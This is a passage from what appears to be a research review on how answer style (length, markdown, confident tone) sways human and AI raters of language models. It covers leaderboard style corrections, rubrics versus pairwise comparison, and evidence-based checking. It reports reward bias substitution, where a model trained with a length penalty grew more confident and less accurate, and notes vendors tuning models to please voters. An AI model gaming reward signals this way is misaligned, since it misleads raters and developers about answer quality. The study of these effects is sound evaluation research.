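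To turn these scores into verdicts, the researchers averaged the scores for each statement, found the best cutoff in one study and applied it to the other. Verdicts based on detail were right 65–67% of the time, compared with 50–52% for those based on judged honesty. Averaging many people's scores removes some of their individual errors, so these figures don't show how well one person would do alone.

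Two later studies did measure individual accuracy. In one, people who judged statements only by how detailed they were were right 59% of the time, compared with 54% for people who also considered three other cues. In the other, where the detail group had a rule for turning a score into a verdict, the figures were 66% and 59%. Four interviewers also tried the method on 44 people face to face, judging a statement true if it scored at least six out of ten for detail. They were right 79% of the time, but had no comparison group.

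Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison between one cue and four with 549 people. Those who used only detail, with an explicit rule, were right 67% of the time, and those who used four cues were right 64.2% of the time. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, but the Bayes factor was 1.23, so the results were only about 1.2 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. Without the explicit rule, people who used only detail scored 62.4%, slightly below the four-cue group. The advantage of ignoring the other cues therefore looks small. The replication didn't test the larger advantage over intuition, because it had no group that judged freely.

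An explicit rule could matter because people disagree about whether detail suggests honesty or lying. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 35% of 246 participants thought liars give less detail and 37% thought they give more. The mock jurors in Chalmers and colleagues' study disagreed in the same way. Some distrusted the man accused of rape because he was vague, while others thought the woman remembered so much that her account seemed rehearsed. Telling these jurors only to "consider the level of detail" would have let both groups keep their opinions.

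Verschuere and colleagues caution that their liars lied because the researchers told them to, and that the honest speakers were willing and able to give details about a recent event. With more at stake, liars might add details of their own. The method fits AI answers poorly because a language model can easily add details. Raters might still be able to use the procedure of deciding beforehand what to look for and how it should affect the verdict.

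### What this means for raters

Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most factual errors despite instructions to check facts. They all had the same instructions, so it's unclear whether they would have done worse without them. Steyvers and colleagues, Wu and Aji, and Wen and colleagues didn't compare warned raters with unwarned ones either, so the case for warning raters about style has to rest on less direct evidence.

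A warning that makes raters more skeptical in general lowers the scores they give to answers one at a time, but it doesn't change which answer they prefer in a pairwise comparison, because they trust both a little less. A reward model trained on those choices would learn the same preferences as before. To change the choices, the warning would have to make raters treat the two answers differently, for example by checking the more assertive one instead of giving it credit for its tone.

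Feedback looks more promising for raters than for people trying to detect lies. In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, feedback removed most of the confident advisors' advantage. But those participants saw the same advisor repeatedly and could learn how much to trust that advisor. A rater who sees answers from many unnamed models can't do this as easily. The rater might still learn that a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy in general, especially if the feedback explains which claim was wrong and how to check it.

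Paying for accuracy can help only if extra effort produces better judgments. Verschuere and colleagues offered bonuses, yet people who judged honesty however they liked remained near chance, probably because trying harder doesn't reveal cues that aren't there. Wen and colleagues also paid more for correct judgments, but their evaluators still accepted many wrong answers. Neither experiment had an unpaid comparison group. A bonus could be more useful when a rater can look up a fact, such as a date, if the bonus is worth more than the time the search takes.

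If every confident answer in a practice set is wrong, raters may learn to reject confident answers, much as Masip and colleagues' participants learned to judge statements as lies. A fairer set would include right and wrong examples of both confident and hedged answers. The people running the project could then count how many right answers raters reject as well as how many errors they catch.

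## Can style be removed before rating or corrected for afterwards?

Instead of warning raters about style, a project could remove it from the answers before rating, or let people vote as usual and adjust the results afterwards. Removing headings and other formatting is easy and prevents them from misleading raters, but removing differences in length or tone risks changing what the answers claim. Adjusting the votes leaves the answers unchanged, but it may remove credit for real quality along with the effect of style.

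### Plain text and rewriting

The simplest method is to strip out the markdown, so that headings, bold type and bullet points become ordinary text. This keeps every word, and so most of the claims, but makes some answers harder to use. A table of drug doses turns into a string of numbers, and the steps for resetting a router run together. Showing every answer in one standard format, as SciArena does, avoids some of these problems.

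It is unclear whether plain text would change people's choices much. The two people in Soumik's small test only slightly preferred markdown, and a study would need about 400 independent verdicts, not 60, to have a good chance of telling a preference that weak from an even split. In a loose parallel, the courtroom experiments with veils found that hiding part of a witness's face didn't make observers worse at detecting lies.

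A more thorough method is to have a language model rewrite both answers in the same style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this on AI judges, which tend to favor their own answers. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in an "attractive" or humorous style, and checked that the rewriting had little effect on meaning. For the larger of two Qwen judges, the measure of self-preference fell from 2.0% to 1.4% with the attractive style and 1.2% with the humorous style. For the smaller judge, it fell from 8.4% to 7.2% and 5.9%. Most of the bias remained, perhaps because the judges also favored the content of their own answers. Human raters might react differently to rewritten answers.

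Rewriting can also destroy information. If a model rewrites the two answers about Swiss women's suffrage in the same confident tone, the correct answer loses its "as far as I know", and the rater can no longer see that it expressed less certainty than the other. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, hedges helped people judge a model's answers when the hedges matched the probabilities that model had assigned. A safer rewrite would keep each hedge and standardize only its wording. Even then, a good rewriter may make a muddled explanation clear, giving the worse answer credit for clarity it didn't have.

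To check a rewrite, someone should list the claims in each version and compare the lists for anything lost or added. The lists need to include numbers, names, conditions, negations and degrees of certainty. An overall similarity score isn't enough, because it would barely change if 1971 became 1959. If a rewriter alters 1% of claims and each answer makes 20, about 18% of answers will contain at least one altered claim. It is also useful to plant known errors in some answers and count how many survive the rewrite, since a capable model may correct them without being asked.

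### Matching lengths

A project can match lengths by giving both models the same word limit or by keeping only pairs that are about equally long. A word limit changes the task, because a model that would have used 400 words to cover the exceptions has to leave some out. Shortening the longer answer afterwards is worse. When Soumik compared complete answers with shortened copies, AI judges rightly preferred the complete ones 88–100% of the time.

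Keeping only the matched pairs leaves the answers unchanged but discards data. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with EmoPrefer in *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation*. In this benchmark, people watch a video clip and choose the better of two AI descriptions of the emotions in it, and AI judges try to predict their choice. The researchers counted two descriptions as matched if their lengths differed by less than 15% of the longer one. Only 310 of 1,625 pairs qualified, and one of 574 did in an earlier version of the benchmark.

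The researchers wanted to find out whether a judge has to look at the video to do well. They built simple predictors that used only the length of each description or which AI system had written it, without access to the video or the text of the descriptions. The table compares these predictors with judges the researchers had trained on the task. The score works much like accuracy, and random guessing gets about 50.

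| What the predictor used | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| Names of the two systems only | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| Lengths and names | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Both descriptions | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Both descriptions, video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 |

Matching the descriptions' lengths made length useless as a cue, but knowing which system wrote each description remained almost as useful as before. The trained judges weren't told the systems' names, but they could probably infer them. A simple word-counting program identified which of seven systems wrote a description with 99.5% accuracy. The systems' win rates also ranged from 32% to 79%. When people had chosen the description from the system with the lower win rate, the trained judges still chose the other system's description 63–80% of the time.

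None of this proves that people chose by style. A system that describes emotions better should win more often, and its wording would still identify it. But the audit does show that a judge can score as well as the best ones here without checking anything against the video. Yang and colleagues also trained a judge to ignore both length and the systems' win rates. It scored 50.5, no better than guessing, but they note that this training may have removed real signs of quality. They recommend pairing descriptions so that neither system in a pairing wins more often than the other, which would make the systems' names useless for prediction.

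### Adjusting the votes

The usual correction fits the Bradley–Terry model with a style term, as Miroyan and colleagues did for Search Arena:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength (called $s$ earlier), $z$ is a style measure such as length in standard deviations, $\gamma$ is its coefficient, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. If two models are equally strong, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and one answer is one standard deviation longer than the other, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning.

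Suppose that model A is stronger by 0.1 but B's answers are usually one standard deviation longer. A has about a 46% chance of winning a typical contest, since $\sigma(0.1 - 0.25)$ is about .46. An ordinary ranking would therefore put B first, but correcting for length would put A first.

The software can estimate strength and style separately because a model's answers vary in length. In effect, it compares how a model does when its answer is longer than the opponent's with how it does when its answer is shorter. If B's answers were always exactly one standard deviation longer than A's, and raters never compared either model with a third, the software couldn't estimate from the votes how much of B's lead came from length.

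The idea of correcting for length came to leaderboards from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with AI judges, includes a similar correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that this correction lowered a new training method's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30, so some of the method's apparent success was associated with longer answers.

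Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, applied the correction to human votes in 2024. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, describes the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). It controlled for length and for the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. It divided the difference between two answers on each feature by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest coefficient, .249, and none of the others exceeded .031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to .111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

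The correction moved some models a long way. The table shows five models' positions in the overall ranking, which allows ties.

| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected for length | Corrected for markdown | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

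In 2025, Arena tried adding emoji and emotional tone to its style correction. A language model rated the tone from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena had already said that Meta customized this version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A style correction can thus reduce the benefit of tuning a model to please voters, at least where the tuning changes something the correction measures.

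Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search in August 2025, because style seemed to have different effects there and it wanted to study them. In May 2026, Arena added terms to correct for two other biases in votes from direct chats that it had turned into comparisons. One favored the answer on the left, and the other favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

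The term for position is easy to defend, because appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better. Length and formatting are harder cases.

### Does the correction remove bias or quality?

Suppose voters in one city like long answers for their own sake. Voters in another don't care about length, but longer answers there happen to contain more of what they want to know. In both cities, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong model. The software estimates the same $\gamma$ of 0.25 and deducts the same amount, about 43 points on an Elo-style scale. Because the votes are the same in both cities, they can't show whether the deduction removes a bias, as in the first city, or penalizes a model for being thorough, as in the second.

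LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The same problem appears in the figures on tone, where very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. If so, correcting for tone would penalize a model for following instructions.

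The largest recent test, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analyzed about 137,000 votes on 116 models, cast on the French government's site. It corrected for readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, as well as formatting and length. With everything else held constant, an answer one standard deviation higher in vocabulary variety should beat an equally strong model's answer about 54% of the time. The figure is about 53% for bold type and 52% for length.

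Varied vocabulary may not be a matter of style, since an answer that covers more material probably needs more different words. Length may not be either, since it had no significant effect in Hou and colleagues' analysis once they accounted for content.

The French correction moved thirty-six models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell by 48. Yet adding length and the language measures to the formatting terms raised the share of votes classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Many models are probably so close in strength that a small adjustment reorders them. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the corrected ones measured ability better. They recommend publishing both versions, as Arena does. That seems right, since a model that ranks high only in the uncorrected version deserves a closer look.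 The change in rank doesn't show why voters liked it, however.

An experiment could separate bias from quality by assigning style at random. Researchers would take answers they know to be right or wrong and write several versions of each, varying the padding, formatting and hedging but not the claims. Each rater would see a randomly chosen version of each answer. Any difference in how often two versions of the same answer win must then come from style or chance.

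RM-Bench, a test for reward models, already uses part of this design. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes it as pairing a concise better answer with three versions of a worse one: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. An AI judge using AI-written rubrics generally chose the better answer less often when the worse one was longer or formatted, most clearly on chat and safety questions. Running the same test with human raters would show how often style makes people choose a wrong answer.

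A randomized experiment would also show how large the correction should be. If $\gamma$ is .25 in ordinary votes but only .10 when researchers assign length at random, the usual correction removes .15 too much for each standard deviation of length. But padding an answer shows only the effect of padding, not the value of the extra facts that long answers often contain. A preference for headings may also be reasonable even when the claims are identical. Researchers could test this by having other people use the answers, for example to reset a router, and seeing whether the formatted version helps them finish faster or make fewer mistakes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown, but Arena's work on tone a year later was still observational.

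### When the correction goes into training

A leaderboard correction changes scores after the answers exist. A correction to the reward in RLHF changes which answers the model learns to write, so the model may respond by exploiting another cue that the reward model likes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their experiment, they trained a small Llama model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

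$$r(x, y) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

With $\lambda$ at its highest setting of 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so removing the hedge raises the reward in two ways.

As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, answers shrank from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and that confidence became less reliable at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUC fell from .72 to .65). Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers, but didn't change on a multiple-choice test. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems. The pressure for short answers might lower accuracy by itself, so the rise in confidence is clearer evidence of substitution.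 But the rise was small, the model was small, and it didn't become significantly more sycophantic.

Developers could easily miss such a change, because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another cue, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. This is because training produces new answers that depend on the starting model, so the same corrected reward can improve one model and harm another.

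They also tested a published method for removing the link between reward and length. Across all answers to one benchmark's prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation from .316 to .037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this new correlation was stronger than the original one.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made answers worse in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained model's answers, but their developers hadn't checked whether other biases grew. The remedy is to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select among several new answers, and then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together.

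The same problem may arise more slowly on leaderboards. A developer trying to rank high on a style-controlled leaderboard gains little from longer answers or more bold type, but might still gain from a more confident tone, because none of the style features that LMSYS and Arena describe measures how confident an answer sounds.

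## Do rubrics, separate scores or side-by-side comparison reduce the effect of style?

Correcting votes for style works only for features that someone thought to measure. A project can instead change what it asks raters to do. With a separate score for accuracy, raters can reward a confident tone in a different score. A rubric directs their attention to criteria chosen in advance. A side-by-side comparison makes small differences between answers visible, such as conflicting dates.

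Comparison also avoids differences in how people use a scale, which can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgments on a scale from 1 to 5, and one expert's scores averaged 2.30 while another's averaged 3.65. The experts' rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs (correlations of .78 to .92) than when they gave single scores (.71 to .87).

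A simple model shows what comparison can remove. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is

$$q + \gamma z + b + e$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $z$ and $\gamma$ are the style measure and its coefficient, as before, $b$ is the rater's leniency and $e$ is random error. When the same rater compares answers A and B, the leniency cancels out:

$$(q_A - q_B) + \gamma(z_A - z_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

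Comparing two answers side by side cancels out the effect of style only if both answers have the same style. If their styles differ and they are about equally good, style and chance decide the winner.

### A test with practicing lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise choices, using the same tasks and the same pool of experts for both. The experts were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience, and the 30 realistic tasks included drafting counterarguments to a brief and a checklist for closing a deal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The researchers prompted it for "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" work on six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness, so the answers had an intended order of quality that didn't depend on either rating method.

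The lawyers alternated between methods. On one task they scored three answers, one from each level, with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. On the next they compared three answers in pairs and had to pick a winner each time.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,539 scores | 1,530 choices |
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | .150 | .908 |
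| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations differ much more than the percentages because the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task before ranking the three levels. Each pair of levels received about 17 votes per task. If 17 lawyers each independently choose the better answer 67% of the time, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. So the correlation can be .908 even if individual lawyers disagree with the intended order in a third of their choices.

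Pooling helped the rubrics little because their criteria barely separated the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from two levels on a single criterion, both received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Excellent answers outscored good ones in 13.3% of these comparisons and scored lower in 11.1%. The researchers acknowledge that different rubrics might have done better.

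### Did the lawyers choose quality or length?

The prompts for better answers also produced longer ones. On a typical task, the excellent answers were about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of the pairs the longer answer was meant to be better. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. A method that made lawyers rely *more* on length would therefore have done better on this test.

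To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers took 300 pairs that 12 of the lawyers had already judged and had the model write a new version of each weaker answer. The weaker answers had been shorter than the excellent ones, and the new versions were longer by about the same amount. When the lawyers judged the pairs again, the win rate of the excellent answers, which hadn't changed, fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

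The researchers then split the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives an $L$ of 13.3 percentage points and a $Q$ of 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a plausible range of about 44% to 94%. The calculation assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

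The 66% isn't a measure of bias, because the weaker answers may have improved when the model could write more. The lawyers also didn't simply respond to the number of extra words. In the original pairs, they chose the intended winner 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

The study can't show which method is less affected by style, because nobody scored the lengthened answers with the rubrics. The calculation suggests that the excellent answer would have won about 57% of the comparisons if the two answers had been equally long. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the rubric figure covers a different mix of pairs, and length may have raised it too, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

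Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended winner in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. Because the better answer was nearly always the longer one, this gap could mean that the senior lawyers were worse at recognizing quality or that they were less impressed by length. The groups were also small, with seven senior lawyers and three junior ones.

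Research on essay marking also leaves it unclear whether either rubrics or comparison reduce the effect of style. According to the review in *JudgmentBench*, markers find comparison less demanding than scoring with a rubric, and it can make marks for complex work more reliable. Markers can agree closely under either method, but they may do so because they all respond to the same surface cue.

### When comparison magnifies style

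Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested AI judges using side-by-side comparison and separate scores. They had a model rewrite the losing answer from a pair to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of the judges' side-by-side choices, but only about 9% of the preferences implied by their separate scores.

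The researchers paired an answer that followed all its instructions with one that broke some of them, then made the worse answer more assertive. The judges became much less accurate when they compared the two answers, but not when they scored them separately. This makes it less likely that single scores seem resistant to style only because a seven-point scale hides small differences of every kind. That explanation was plausible because, when two answers had followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

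The judges in these experiments were open models from 2024, and the instructions concerned format, such as the number of paragraphs. Evidence from people is less direct. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected single ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of answers, and the two methods gave different results 59% of the time. Most of these differences involved a tie under one method. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. These results show that the rating method matters, but not which method is less affected by style. The paper's abstract and its worked example are inconsistent about which method favors dense answers.

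Rubrics did better than direct comparison in one study but worse in another. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 could predict which of two pieces of feedback on an essay experts would prefer. On 136 pairs of similar length, it matched the experts' choice 91.9% of the time when it used specific criteria based on the essay, and 78.7% when it compared the feedback directly. In *JudgmentBench*, all eight AI judges recovered the intended order better through comparison than with rubrics.

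The difference may come from matching the lengths or from better criteria. The essay study also used experts' preferences as its standard, so any liking for style that the experts shared would count as correct. Rubrics helped less in *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers questions from 75 academic fields. The best AI judge agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other, and rubrics narrowed that gap from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

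### Rating one sentence at a time

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested finer-grained scoring in medicine. Six physicians rated answers to 100 questions from real patients, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They rated some answers as a whole and others one highlighted sentence at a time, with the rest of the answer visible. The table shows the average correctness scores, where 1 is the best possible.

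| Who wrote the answer | Average length (tokens) | Rated as a whole | Rated by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 106 | .78 | .99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | .92 | .98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | .93 | .93 |

The physicians' answers came last when raters judged whole answers and first when they judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for information. A rater who thinks a short answer leaves too much out may mark it down for correctness, even if everything in it is true. The change in ranking is the best evidence here that changing the format can reduce the effect of length on expert raters, though the researchers didn't vary length separately from the answers' other features.

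Agreement on correctness also rose, from .74 to about .90. Part of that gain may come from the agreement statistic, which is high whenever nearly all the ratings are the same, and nearly every sentence was correct. Agreement on relevance fell from .71 to about .30, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the text around it. In both formats, raters agreed poorly about whether an answer communicated the risks, which they could judge only by noticing what was missing.

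Rating up to six sentences took nearly twice as long as rating the whole answer. Rating only three brought the time back down and still gave similar results. Sampling three sentences may be fine for estimating a model's average rating, but it is a poor way to approve a particular answer. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer gives a dangerous dose, a random sample of three will include it only 37.5% of the time.

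Detailed error marking also works when raters see two texts side by side. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations shown together, or just chose the better of two. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%.

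Translators also agreed most about which translation was better when they saw both and marked the errors, though their agreement was still only fair. In both side-by-side formats, they agreed most about the shortest passages. Song and colleagues suggest that weighing many things at once may let length influence raters more, and that marking errors makes the decision clearer.

### Keeping separate scores separate

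To address the bias they found, Wu and Aji proposed scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. A detailed explanation of black holes can be accurate but useless to an eight-year-old, and a single score doesn't show that difference.

Hosking and colleagues' test with mismatched answers suggests that people may not judge criteria separately even when a form asks for separate scores. The cause was probably the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Thorndike in 1920. Education researchers have also found halo effects across the criteria of essay rubrics.

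If a confident tone makes a good impression, it may raise the scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language all at once. The form then appears to record three strengths when the rater noticed only one. Averaging the scores won't remove the error, because all three are too high.

Having different people score accuracy and language prevents one score from influencing the other, but the person scoring accuracy may still be swayed by a confident tone. Asking that person to judge individual claims before giving any overall score should help more. A project can test its rating form by checking whether versions of an answer that differ only in tone get the same average accuracy score.

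### What a rubric has to contain

Suppose a prompt asks why the Moon has phases. With the criterion "Is the explanation accurate?", raters must still make the judgment that style can distort. A better rubric awards points for saying that the phases depend on how much of the Moon's sunlit half we can see, and deducts points for attributing them to Earth's shadow. A rater who knows no astronomy can apply these two criteria, however confident the answer sounds, provided the rubric's writer got the astronomy right.

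Criteria like these suit yes-or-no judgments. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) switched to such judgments for some qualities after finding that even experts struggled to apply five levels accurately. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), replacing three levels with two raised agreement between people and AI judges by about 20 percentage points. Much of that gain may be arithmetic, because random guessing scores about .50 on the measure used when there are two equally common options and .33 when there are three.

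A rubric that only awards points favors long answers, because extra text can earn points but never lose them. Deductions for false or irrelevant claims counter this, but they can also cancel out real differences. When GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics, the average points earned rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 10.3 for excellent ones, but the average deduction also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0, so the totals were almost the same, at 7.5 and 7.3. The excellent answers, which were longer, may have contained more mistakes, or the AI judge may have found more to object to because of their length.

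The criteria also have to distinguish between the answers raters will see, because a rubric of basic points will produce ties if every answer covers them. One way to find better criteria is to compare pairs of answers and write down what makes one better. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this automatically while a model is training. In its experiments, rubrics written by people were often significantly better for training than rubrics written by a model.

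A rubric can't list every false claim a model might make, so it should include an open item where raters quote any other statement they believe is false. A second person can then check whether the quoted statement is false.

### Choosing a format

Yes-or-no criteria about specific claims work best for factual questions with known answers. They show why an answer lost points and give tone the least opportunity to affect the score. Relevance and completeness are better judged on the whole answer, preferably with a list of points or risks it should mention.

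Side-by-side comparison suits qualities that are hard to list in advance, such as how persuasive a brief is, and projects that need a ranking and have many raters. The answers should be similar in length where possible, and raters should be able to call a tie so that a trivial difference in style doesn't have to decide the result. If accuracy matters too, raters can mark the errors in both answers before choosing, as the translators did.

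A project that has to decide whether an answer is good enough to use needs a single score or a rubric with a pass mark instead.

Comparison loses its speed advantage as the number of answers grows, because $n$ answers make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. At the lawyers' median times, comparing every pair would be faster than using the rubric for up to five answers, about equal for six and slower beyond that. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people judge eight texts. Comparing all 28 pairs took 61 minutes on average, while scoring all eight texts took 26. Some people comparing pairs found the texts repetitive and began to skim, which probably makes style matter more. Larger projects can avoid this by giving each rater only some of the pairs.

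None of these formats gives raters knowledge they lack. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that people who compare programs without understanding the code may still rely on style.

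## Do evidence and checking tools make raters less dependent on style?

A rater who can see that an answer gives the wrong date doesn't have to judge the answer by its style. If presentation is a poor guide to correctness, better information should help raters more than advice on how to read answers. That information might be a reliable source, the result of running a program, or an expert's opinion.

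Evidence helps only if raters use it, and style can affect whether they do. In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, people with a confident advisor were less likely to pay to find out whether the advisor was right. Raters might similarly open a source when an answer sounds unsure and skip it when the answer sounds certain. They would become more accurate overall but would still tend to miss errors in confident answers. Most experiments with evidence measure only accuracy, so they can't rule this out.

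### Interviews that produce something to check

Lie-detection researchers had a similar problem, since liars and honest people tell their stories in much the same way. Some researchers responded by changing what interviewers ask. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reviews several such methods, including the strategic use of evidence and the verifiability approach.

The wallet experiment, in which interviewers kept quiet about the fingerprints, is an example of the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer asks for a free account and then reveals the evidence in steps, from vague to precise. For instance, the interviewer might first mention information that the suspect recently visited the central station, and finally show camera footage of the suspect collecting a package there at 7:30 p.m. on a particular date. A liar who has denied being at the station must either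 contradict the footage or change the story.

In a meta-analysis of eight studies that Vrij and colleagues cite, liars contradicted the evidence more than honest people did, by 1.06 standard deviations. Assuming normal distributions, a randomly chosen liar would contradict it more than a randomly chosen honest person about 77% of the time. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, are skeptical of most lie-detection methods but consider comparing statements with the evidence by far the most promising one that people can use, because it can show that a liar's account contradicts the evidence. They warn that honest people contradict the evidence too, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further, not proof of guilt.

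The method takes practice. In *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026), 78 Chinese laypeople each interviewed someone playing a suspect in a bomb plot. Untrained interviewers judged 46.2% of the suspects correctly, and those who had only received instruction judged 61.5% correctly, which wasn't significantly better. Interviewers who had also practiced on two AI-simulated suspects, with feedback, scored 88.5%. Nearly all of their advantage over the untrained group came from believing honest suspects. They believed all 13, while the untrained group believed only 3 of 13. They caught 10 of 13 liars, compared with 9 for the untrained group. With 26 interviewers per group, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that evidence can protect honest people as well as expose liars.

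The verifiability approach looks for details that an investigator could check, such as a named companion, a receipt or a phone call. Liars want to sound detailed but fear being checked, so they should offer fewer of these details than truth-tellers. Palena, Caso and colleagues pooled 20 comparisons in *The Verifiability Approach* and found that liars did offer fewer, by 0.42 standard deviations. The difference is about 0.80 when interviewers ask for checkable details beforehand, according to Vrij and colleagues. But when Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) repeated an experiment of that kind with 72 people in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, the difference was 0.49, less than half the original 1.14. Counting all details, checkable or not, distinguished liars better (0.80).

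Counting checkable details would do little to help raters judge AI answers, since a model can easily invent them. Comparing a statement with independent evidence should transfer much better to AI answers, but the rater needs access to that evidence.

### Reference answers and source documents

A reference answer is usually the evidence that takes the least work to provide, because someone writes it once and every rater of that prompt can use it. The best recent tests of its value used AI judges rather than people. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for factual errors in summaries of news articles. Giving it a human-written summary along with the article raised the share of errors it caught from 84% to 93%. But false alarms rose from 31% to 70%, apparently because the judge treated differences from the reference as errors, even though two good summaries can include different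 facts. On another dataset, where the reference was a known answer, adding it to the source material raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

Giving raters a wrong reference solution can do more harm than giving them none. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI markers that were given a deliberately wrong solution sometimes gave correct student answers almost no marks. A human rater who knows physics might notice the mistake, but one who needs the reference probably wouldn't.

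Source documents take longer to read, but they don't make one writer's answer the standard. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged whether the sources cited in AI answers supported the claims. They agreed with an AI evaluator on 69% of claims, and were stricter in 85% of the disagreements. Visitors to Search Arena, by contrast, seemed to reward even irrelevant citations. The difference may be due to the researchers' instructions to open the sources. But nobody rated the same answers without the sources, so the study can't show how much they improved accuracy or reduced the effect of style.

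### Checking one claim at a time

Raters can find errors more systematically if they split an answer into single claims and look for evidence on each. Suppose that a model answers a question about Marie Curie as follows:

Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She discovered polonium and radium with her husband, Pierre, and became the first person to win two Nobel Prizes, one in physics and one in chemistry.

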